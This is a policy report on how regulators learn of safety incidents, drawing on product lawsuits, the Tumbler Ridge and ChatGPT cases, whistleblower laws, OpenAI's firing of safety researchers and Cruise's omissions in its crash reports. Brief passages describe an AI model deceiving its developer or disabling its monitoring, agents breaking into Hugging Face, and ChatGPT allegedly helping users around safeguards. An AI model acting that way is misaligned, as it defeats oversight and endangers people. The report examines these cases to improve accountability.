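A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, normally someone who has been harmed and can find a lawyer. Product cases are expensive, and lawyers who take a share of the winnings prefer clients with severe injuries. The owner of a car that stalls and coasts safely to the side of the road has little reason to sue, even though the car may have the same defect as one that kills its driver. An AI model that deceives its developer during an internal test has no injured plaintiff. Civil discovery will almost never uncover such an incident, even though California's SB 53 can make it reportable.

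Lawsuits are also slow, and other people keep using the product in the meantime. Confidentiality can make that period much longer. In 2019, Reuters examined the 115 biggest product liability cases that federal courts had consolidated over the previous 20 years and found that litigants had filed information relevant to public health and safety under seal in 55 of them (Claims Journal, 2019). These cases involved products that millions of people used, including cars, drugs and guns.

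Judges are supposed to weigh the public's interest before they allow information to be sealed. In 85% of the cases with sealed health and safety information, they gave no explanation, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2019), a health law center at Harvard. Dan Levine, one of the Reuters journalists, told Congress that judges seldom do the weighing the law requires, though he accepted that some secrecy is legitimate, for instance to protect medical records or a trade secret such as the Coca-Cola recipe (Levine, 2019).

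The Reuters count probably understates how much evidence is out of public view, because it covers only documents filed with a court under seal. It leaves out documents that a company handed over under a protective order but that nobody filed. But these were enormous cases with a lot at stake for the defendants, so the share of ordinary product cases with sealed safety evidence might be lower.

Secrecy in one case can still matter years later. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) describes how one judge protected the secrets of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and how another was still keeping opioid companies' information secret 15 years later. Some of the later secrecy also protected the government. *Opioid Multidistrict Litigation Secrecy* (2019) explains that the public needed the withheld information to understand why the Drug Enforcement Administration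 had failed to detect suspicious sales.

Plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to these arrangements, as they did in the Firestone tire lawsuits. A lawyer who accepts a broad protective order may get the documents months sooner than one who fights over each page. That helps the client, but the regulator may never see the documents.

### The case for relying on lawsuits anyway

Some legal scholars still regard lawsuits as an important source of information for regulators. Wendy Wagner argues that a manufacturer knows far more about its product's risks than a regulator does and has little reason to share bad news. An injured person's lawyer has a financial motive to look for it, and a judge can force the company to answer.

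Diego Zambrano compares civil discovery with government agencies' subpoenas. Congress often relies on private lawsuits to enforce its laws, and where it does, plaintiffs who request documents do work that agency investigators would otherwise have to do. On this view, discovery also affects companies that nobody has sued, because their managers know that a lawyer may one day read their email.

The obvious objection to discovery in lawsuits is that searching millions of documents is expensive, and a company may settle a weak claim because that is cheaper than the search. Private lawyers also choose cases for the damages they might win, which is a poor guide to where the public faces the greatest danger. The threat of discovery may also lead employees to put less in writing, which would leave regulators with less to find.

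The GM case supports Wagner on the central point, because a plaintiff's expert established a fact that neither the company's engineers nor the regulator had. It is weaker evidence that the threat of discovery keeps companies careful. GM had been defending lawsuits for decades, and its engineers still let a safety part change without a new part number.

### What the ChatGPT lawsuits have revealed

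In August 2025, the parents of a California high school student sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his death. The case is Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the first wrongful death suit of its kind against the company.

The most important records to emerge from the lawsuit so far are the son's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI submitted transcripts to the court under seal, which OpenAI (2025) presented as part of a careful approach to a sensitive case. The parents wanted less secrecy than the company did. In December 2025, OpenAI said that the family wanted only a selected portion to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

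Transcripts are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't prove whether those words caused a death. They also can't show whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the conversation or what they decided to do about it. A plaintiff needs internal messages and testimony from employees to show that.

By September 2026, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, and most concerned ChatGPT, according to a count by the US broadcaster NPR in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). That was before 30 new complaints over a single shooting. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more cases in October. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the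 gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If judges accept such arguments early on, those cases could end before the plaintiffs see any internal records.

### How the Tumbler Ridge ban became known

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI's automated systems had earlier flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but told nobody outside the company. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the shooting.

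OpenAI had a chance to tell the provincial government at a meeting it had already arranged with British Columbia officials for the day after the shooting. According to SeekYourSounds, the province says OpenAI didn't mention its concerns about the shooter's account at that meeting and asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) a day later. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the attack.

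The public learned about the ban from the press. By February 21, eleven days after the shooting, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that employees had raised the alarm months before. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it had banned the account without referring the user to police. The first US lawsuits over the attack came in April, so civil discovery played no part in this disclosure, and the plaintiffs built on what newspapers had already reported.

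They also went further, and OpenAI disputes part of what they added.

| Claim | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell police | Press reports | OpenAI confirms it |
| Staff considered alerting police | Press reports | OpenAI confirms it |
| Safety staff recommended a report and leaders overruled them | Lawsuits, citing whistleblowers in the press | Unproven |
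| The public relations team made the decision | Lawsuits filed in September | OpenAI denies it |
| ChatGPT helped the shooter get around its safeguards | Magazine report based on the chats | Judge has ordered the release of most of the chat logs |

The third claim matters most. The *Journal* reported that staff debated whether to report the account and decided not to because it didn't meet the company's test of an imminent threat, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). The lawsuits allege that the safety team wanted to call the police and senior executives refused. British Columbia, which filed its own suit on September 21, bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

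The fourth claim has even less support. Thirty people who were at the school during the attack alleged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, or someone under him had made the decision and that Altman had approved it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon. Emails and sworn testimony could show who is right. In his April apology, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, but he didn't explain who had decided this.

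### Whether any law required a report

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the account, and would have broken no US law had the events happened in the United States. Canada's privacy law allows a company to give personal information to the authorities in an emergency but doesn't require it to. The US Stored Communications Act has a similar exception for a provider that believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

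The matter was not reportable, as this report uses the term. SB 53 was not yet law when OpenAI banned the account, and it probably wouldn't have covered the shooting anyway. The shooting killed eight people and hurt roughly two dozen, well short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and advice about guns isn't the kind of weapons help that the law lists.

Other businesses face stricter rules. Online providers in the United States must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but they don't have to search for it. Van Dort notes that the largest can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Banks must flag transactions they link to money laundering, and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, as Giansante (2026) points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms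 to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life. It isn't clear that the rule covers private conversations with a chatbot.

A reasonable argument against copying these rules for chatbots is that a company facing large fines would probably report many harmless users, and OpenAI has warned that police visits to people who have done nothing wrong can be distressing. Van Dort suggests sending flagged messages to independent experts, who would decide which ones should reach the police. The company would no longer make that decision, but the experts would still see only what its systems had flagged.

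Canada had not settled the question by the fall. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving violence or self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

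### The fight over the chat logs

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 for information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. OpenAI didn't provide it. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner still didn't have the information more than eight months after first asking for it.

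The lawsuits moved faster, and the shooter's chat logs were before the federal court in San Francisco by early November. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep them sealed. On December 3 she refused a blanket seal and ordered most of the logs released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

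Corley rejected all of OpenAI's main arguments for the seal. The company cited the continuing police investigation, but the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy. OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed the seal. OpenAI also failed to persuade her that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did allow the parties to hold back conversations about making weapons and explosives while they work out a narrower request.

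A judge deciding whether to seal records is supposed to ask for specific reasons and explain her answer, as this one did, but the case may not be typical. The magazine *Mother Jones* had already published parts of the conversations, which made a blanket seal harder to defend, and the case was getting more attention than most product lawsuits do. The comparison with the privacy commissioner isn't entirely fair either, because the commissioner wants internal policies as well as chats and is trying to enforce a Canadian order against an American company. Even so, private plaintiffs and a newspaper's sources got further in ten months than the regulator did.

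### Subpoenas without a plaintiff

Some American authorities can demand similar evidence without a lawsuit. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

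These demands resemble document requests and depositions in a lawsuit, but the FTC can make them even if an incident hurt nobody and no lawyer expects to be paid from damages. It can also ask two competitors the same questions and compare their answers, while a private plaintiff can mostly get only records relevant to one claim against one company.

The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive business practices, so the agency has to connect a safety failure to something like a misleading promise to customers. That would be hard to do for a dangerous model that its maker has never released or advertised. The law also generally prevents the FTC from publishing documents it obtains by subpoena, so outsiders may learn little unless the agency sues or issues a report.

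The process can also be slow. In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into AI chatbots under its power to study markets, which also lets it issue subpoenas. Such studies generally end in a report but can take years (Claims Journal, 2025). Agency staff still have to decide which questions to ask. NHTSA had the power to demand GM's records and had a trooper's report that pointed to the ignition switch, but it never opened an investigation.

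## Hyundai and the AI companies: employees who report from inside

A regulator that can demand a company's records still has to know which ones to ask for. NHTSA didn't know this in the case of GM's ignition switch, although several people inside GM knew parts of it. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, flew to Washington and gave the agency internal evidence about failing engines. Hyundai fired him, and five years later the US government awarded him more than $24 million. Regulators may need insiders at AI companies even more, because sometimes nobody outside the company can know that an incident happened. But the law protects only some of those insiders, and neither California nor the EU offers them a reward.

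### What Kim gave NHTSA

Kim's evidence concerned engines that could seize up and catch fire. Posky (2021) reports in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million* that Kim brought a report by Hyundai's quality control team and told NHTSA that the company was doing too little about the suspected defect. His law firm, Constantine Cannon, says his evidence showed that Hyundai and its sister company Kia had hidden the defect from regulators.

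NHTSA could have learned from drivers' complaints that the engines were failing, and it already knew there was a problem because Hyundai had recalled some of the cars in 2015. But complaints can't show when a manufacturer found out about a defect or how far its engineers thought the defect extended. Those facts determine whether the company met its five-day deadline for reporting a defect, and an internal quality report can help establish both.

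After Kim came forward, NHTSA found that the two companies had been late in recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information about the defects, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021). These violations concerned defect notices rather than reports of individual crashes, but in both cases the regulator has the company's account and needs a second one to check it against.

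Hyundai fired Kim in November 2016 and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2017, a South Korean government commission told the company to reinstate him. NHTSA reached its settlements with Hyundai and Kia in November 2020, about four years after Kim's trip to Washington, and announced his award a year later. Kim couldn't have counted on the money when he made the trip, because Congress had created the award program only in 2015 and NHTSA had not yet paid anyone.

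### How NHTSA calculated the award

A whistleblower's share depends on what the government collects, which can be much less than the announced penalty. Hyundai and Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million, of which $81 million went to the government. The companies had to spend part of the rest on safety measures, and NHTSA deferred the remainder, which it would demand only if they broke the agreement.

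The law allows an award of 10% to 30% of the amount collected, so Kim could have received between $8.1 million and $24.3 million. NHTSA gave him the maximum, which suggests that it thought his information was very valuable. That was still only about 12% of the headline penalty.

Congress had told NHTSA to write rules for the program within 18 months, by the middle of 2017. The agency proposed them in April 2023 and issued the final version in December 2024 without substantive changes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA promulgates final rule on whistleblower program* (2025). Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025) reports that the new administration then put off enforcing them until March 20, 2025. So for most of the program's first decade, an employee deciding whether to come forward could rely on the statute but had no settled procedure for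 applying. NHTSA appears not to have made another award since Kim's.

The rule, NHTSA's *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2024), covers current and former employees and contractors of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships. To receive an award, they must supply "original information" and the government must collect more than $1 million, according to Covington's *NHTSA publishes whistleblower program final rule* (2024). The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Life Is a Highway* quotes the definition of a whistleblower, which also includes people who reveal a violation of "any notification or reporting requirement" in the vehicle safety law, so the information doesn't have to concern a defect.

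That wording would cover a case like Honda's. A Honda employee noticed in 2011 that the company's early warning reports were missing claims, and Honda eventually paid $70 million. Under the current rule, an employee who had reported the problem to NHTSA could have received between $7 million and $21 million. Failures to report crashes under the Standing General Order would probably count too, because NHTSA issued that order under the same law.

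### What a regulator needs from a tip

Samuel Boyden, the State Farm analyst who warned NHTSA about Firestone tires, had 21 reports of failures but no evidence of what Firestone knew. Kim had evidence from inside Hyundai. That difference helps explain why Kim's tip led to a penalty, though it doesn't excuse NHTSA for ignoring Boyden. An agency can open an investigation based on a pattern of failures, but it usually needs the company's own documents to prove that the company reported late or falsely.

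At an AI developer, the most useful documents might be a log of a model switching off its monitoring and the messages in which managers decide not to report the incident. The log would show what the model did, while the messages would show when the developer knew, who made the decision, and possibly whether anyone honestly believed the law didn't cover the incident. Because SB 53 excuses honest and reasonable mistakes about catastrophic risk, a regulator with only the log may lose a case.

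An employee can report an incident without taking documents. The date of the incident, the name of the system and the name of the person who wrote the summary can be enough for the regulator to demand the specific records. This is safer for the employee, but it gives the company time to prepare its explanation, and the tip is useless if the agency never demands the records.

The disclosures about the Tumbler Ridge shooting show the limits of going to the press instead of a regulator. Reporters can't compel a company to answer, and people still dispute who at OpenAI decided not to call the police. The insiders may have had no better option, since no regulator oversaw the decision.

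### Who can speak up under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous behavior clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the computers used for training probably doesn't, even if that engineer is the first to see a model tampering with its logs. Contractors and people who work for an outside evaluation company don't qualify.

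A covered employee can raise a concern that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the duty to report critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. For an unreported incident, a violation is much easier to establish than a danger, because the employee only has to point to an incident that the company should have reported and didn't.

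The law lists the people whom a covered employee may tell:

- the state attorney general, who also runs a whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list doesn't include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports, or journalists, state legislators or independent safety researchers. Developers may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

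Most of an AI company's staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. An engineer outside the safety team who tells an agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, about a missing incident report should therefore have some protection. The narrow definition in SB 53 matters more when an employee sees a serious danger that breaks no law, because a safety researcher is protected in that case but other engineers may not be.

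Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about the disclosures at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director the employee has accused. This process does not send the disclosure to the state. An anonymous employee may also be easy to identify, because sometimes only five or six people know about an incident.

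The internal channel could still help a regulator later, because SB 53 leaves room to argue about when a developer discovered an incident. A company would find it hard to claim that it had not discovered an incident if it had received a detailed anonymous disclosure and sent monthly replies about it. It could make that claim more easily if an employee had only mentioned the incident in a meeting.

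### Wider protection in Europe and a stalled bill in Congress

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. The inbox is valuable because an agency often can't use a first message without more detail. Boyden's anonymized reports to NHTSA needed that kind of follow-up.

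The EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law, bars retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU rules. It began to cover the AI Act on August 2, 2026, after the tool was introduced. Its definition of who can report is far wider than California's and includes employees in any role, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

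The main weakness of Europe's protections is their geographic reach. The directive is carried out through national laws in Europe, but most of the leading AI developers are American. A researcher in San Francisco can send documents to the AI Office, but a European court probably couldn't do much for that researcher if they were fired in California.

A proposed federal law would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu would lead a House version. The bill would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or serious safety failures. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and twice the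 lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it was still in committee in June 2026. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

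| Channel | Who can use it | Whom they can tell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's program | Employees and contractors of vehicle makers, suppliers and dealerships | NHTSA | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if above $1 million |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues | None |
| EU directive and AI Office tool | Anyone with a work connection to the company, including contractors | AI Office, national authorities, sometimes the press | None |
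| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | AI company staff | Congress, Justice Department, managers | None |

AI company staff can sometimes use a whistleblower program that lawmakers designed for financial misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked it to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). The SEC investigates whether a company misled investors or obstructed people who wanted to report that, so an employee who knows about a dangerous model would have to show that investors had reason to care.

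### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

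OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes more detailed reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In September, a news article described a new OpenAI model, Astra, whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to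 Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in messages set to disappear. OpenAI had some reason to worry about its secrets, since police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting room.

The researchers deny leaking to the press and say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, defend their conduct. Each also posted a short explanation on social media, and Forlini and ABC News report what they wrote:

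- **Korbak** wrote in his post that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along.
- **Wang** wrote in her post that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
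- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In his post, he wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts are partly compatible. All three researchers could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule, especially if the rules were unclear. OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine rule more harshly against people whose views it found inconvenient. Outsiders can't determine what happened without the policies and the messages, which OpenAI hasn't published.

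SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their account is entirely right. Their jobs probably made them covered employees, but METR and Greenblatt aren't on the law's list of protected recipients. Concerns they raised with managers would be protected only if they met the law's test of danger or involved a violation. Hyundai had likewise accused Kim of leaking trade secrets, but he had at least taken his documents to a government agency. Information that proves a safety violation is often confidential, so an employer can nearly always call disclosing it a breach of confidence.

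Neither side has suggested that any of the three had reported an incident to a regulator or tried to, so the dismissals are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat someone who did. They also don't show that fewer staff are now willing to come forward, because nobody has published a count of tips from before and after the dismissals. The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are in a position to know, but they also have a stake in the dispute.

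The company was willing to ask for access to personal phones, and it treated disappearing messages to a safety researcher as suspicious. A cautious employee planning to contact the state attorney general might still reasonably worry about leaving a similar trail. If staff can't tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed, it is safest for them to have none. The letter asks OpenAI to write clear rules for this, which seems sensible whichever account is correct.

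Staff had raised concerns before the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August.

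If the account is accurate, the two employees spoke up, but their warning went no further than the people who had a deadline to meet. It also concerned a hazard, and no incident had yet occurred for OpenAI to report.

Others have left and spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of the New York City Council invited him to a hearing on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such testimony can influence lawmakers, but investigators can't use a general warning to identify specific records to request.

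### Whether protection and money produce more tips

Economists have studied this question mostly in fraud and workplace safety, where there are enough cases to count. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The paper attributes the gap largely to the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the government receive a share of the money recovered. The act applies more often in health care because the government pays for so much of it.

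Health care may differ in other ways. A nurse or billing clerk can perhaps spot a false invoice more easily than a bank employee can spot a false valuation. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, dealt with this problem by comparing American appeals courts, some of which interpret the False Claims Act in ways that make it easier for a whistleblower to win. Where it was easier to win, people filed more lawsuits. The Justice Department also joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlements, so the additional cases don't seem to have been mainly without merit.

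In the same research on frauds, 82% of employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. This figure probably overstates the risk for the average whistleblower, since it leaves out people who stayed anonymous. But an employee considering a tip can't be sure of staying anonymous.

Employees also seem more willing to report problems when losing their job would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workplace safety complaints rose after states increased unemployment benefits. This is a useful test because the benefits changed for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Many AI researchers could quickly find another well-paid job, but some hold company shares worth far more than any unemployment check, and a reputation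 for talking to regulators might put off the few other companies that do similar work.

Rewards create work for the agency. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. NHTSA struggled to follow up a single detailed email in 1998, so an AI regulator with a small staff would need a way to sort the serious tips from the rest.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) bears more directly on AI. In this laboratory experiment, participants decided whether to report a colleague who had broken the law in a way that benefited their group and harmed the public. Money made them more likely to report. The prospect of being judged by others encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm and discouraged it when the public didn't. An employee who reports that a model deceived its developer in a test may get less sympathy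 than one who reports a burning engine, because it is harder to explain why the deception matters.

California could copy NHTSA's award program, but the awards would be much smaller. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could never exceed NHTSA's $1 million threshold. Without the threshold, a 30% share of the penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000, which is probably less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year.

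## Cruise: the part of a crash the regulator was not told about

On the morning of October 3, 2023, more than 100 employees of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, heard that one of its cars had dragged a woman along a San Francisco street the night before. Staff then briefed several government agencies without mentioning the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits, found out probably within a week, and within about three weeks at most. It learned of the dragging from another agency that had seen more of the crash, not from a whistleblower.

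### What the car did

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of that analysis with the state's utilities commission, attached to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at roughly 22 miles per hour. Its driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath.

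The software had lost accurate track of her as she fell, so it recorded the collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull over after a side impact and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position as a place to stop. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

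Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. So the Nissan's driver caused the first part of the crash, and Cruise's software caused the last part, which mattered most to an agency deciding whether these cars were safe.

### Who at Cruise knew

A contractor who photographed the scene that night saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. His pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. The car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, after the rest of the car's data had uploaded.

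Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from other data what had happened. At 3:45 a.m. he posted his finding in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

By then Cruise had spent the night trying to correct early news stories that blamed its car and left out the Nissan. A short clip that Cruise had obtained within minutes of the crash proved the stories wrong. Correcting them was reasonable, but Quinn Emanuel found that executives became so fixated on it that they neglected everything else.

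### What each audience received

| Audience | What Cruise said or showed on October 3 | When the audience got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip without the dragging, and a statement that the car stopped at once | Cruise declined to share it |
| Mayor's office | Full video over a poor connection; no mention of the dragging | Saw it that morning, at least in part |
| NHTSA | Full video, interrupted; no mention of the dragging | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
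| DMV | Disputed video; no mention of the dragging | October 13 |
| Utilities commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played several times; staff confirmed the movement when asked | Saw it that afternoon |

Just after midnight, Cruise's press staff drafted a line that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing it was false. Senior press staff knew after the 6:45 meeting, but the team kept giving reporters the line into the afternoon. Leaders had considered correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. A spokesman wrote that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

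Cruise staff planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions, which they called letting the video "speak for itself". They expected NHTSA to ask about the car's second movement, which a deputy general counsel called the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from their preparation.

NHTSA didn't ask about the car's movement after the impact. Wood was showing the video from his home computer, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two people at the meeting recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said this first. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.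 A Cruise lawyer wrote afterward that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the file.

Cruise sent NHTSA the file at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later, it filed the written crash report required by NHTSA's Standing General Order and left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had written the draft. Company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel who had discussed the issue that morning. In the ten-day update, Cruise repeated its account and said there was nothing new. It first described the dragging in a crash report on November 3, after GM had pressed it to do so. NHTSA treated both earlier reports as violations.

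NHTSA's staff could therefore find the omission by comparing the written report with the video Cruise had sent the same afternoon, which showed the dragging.

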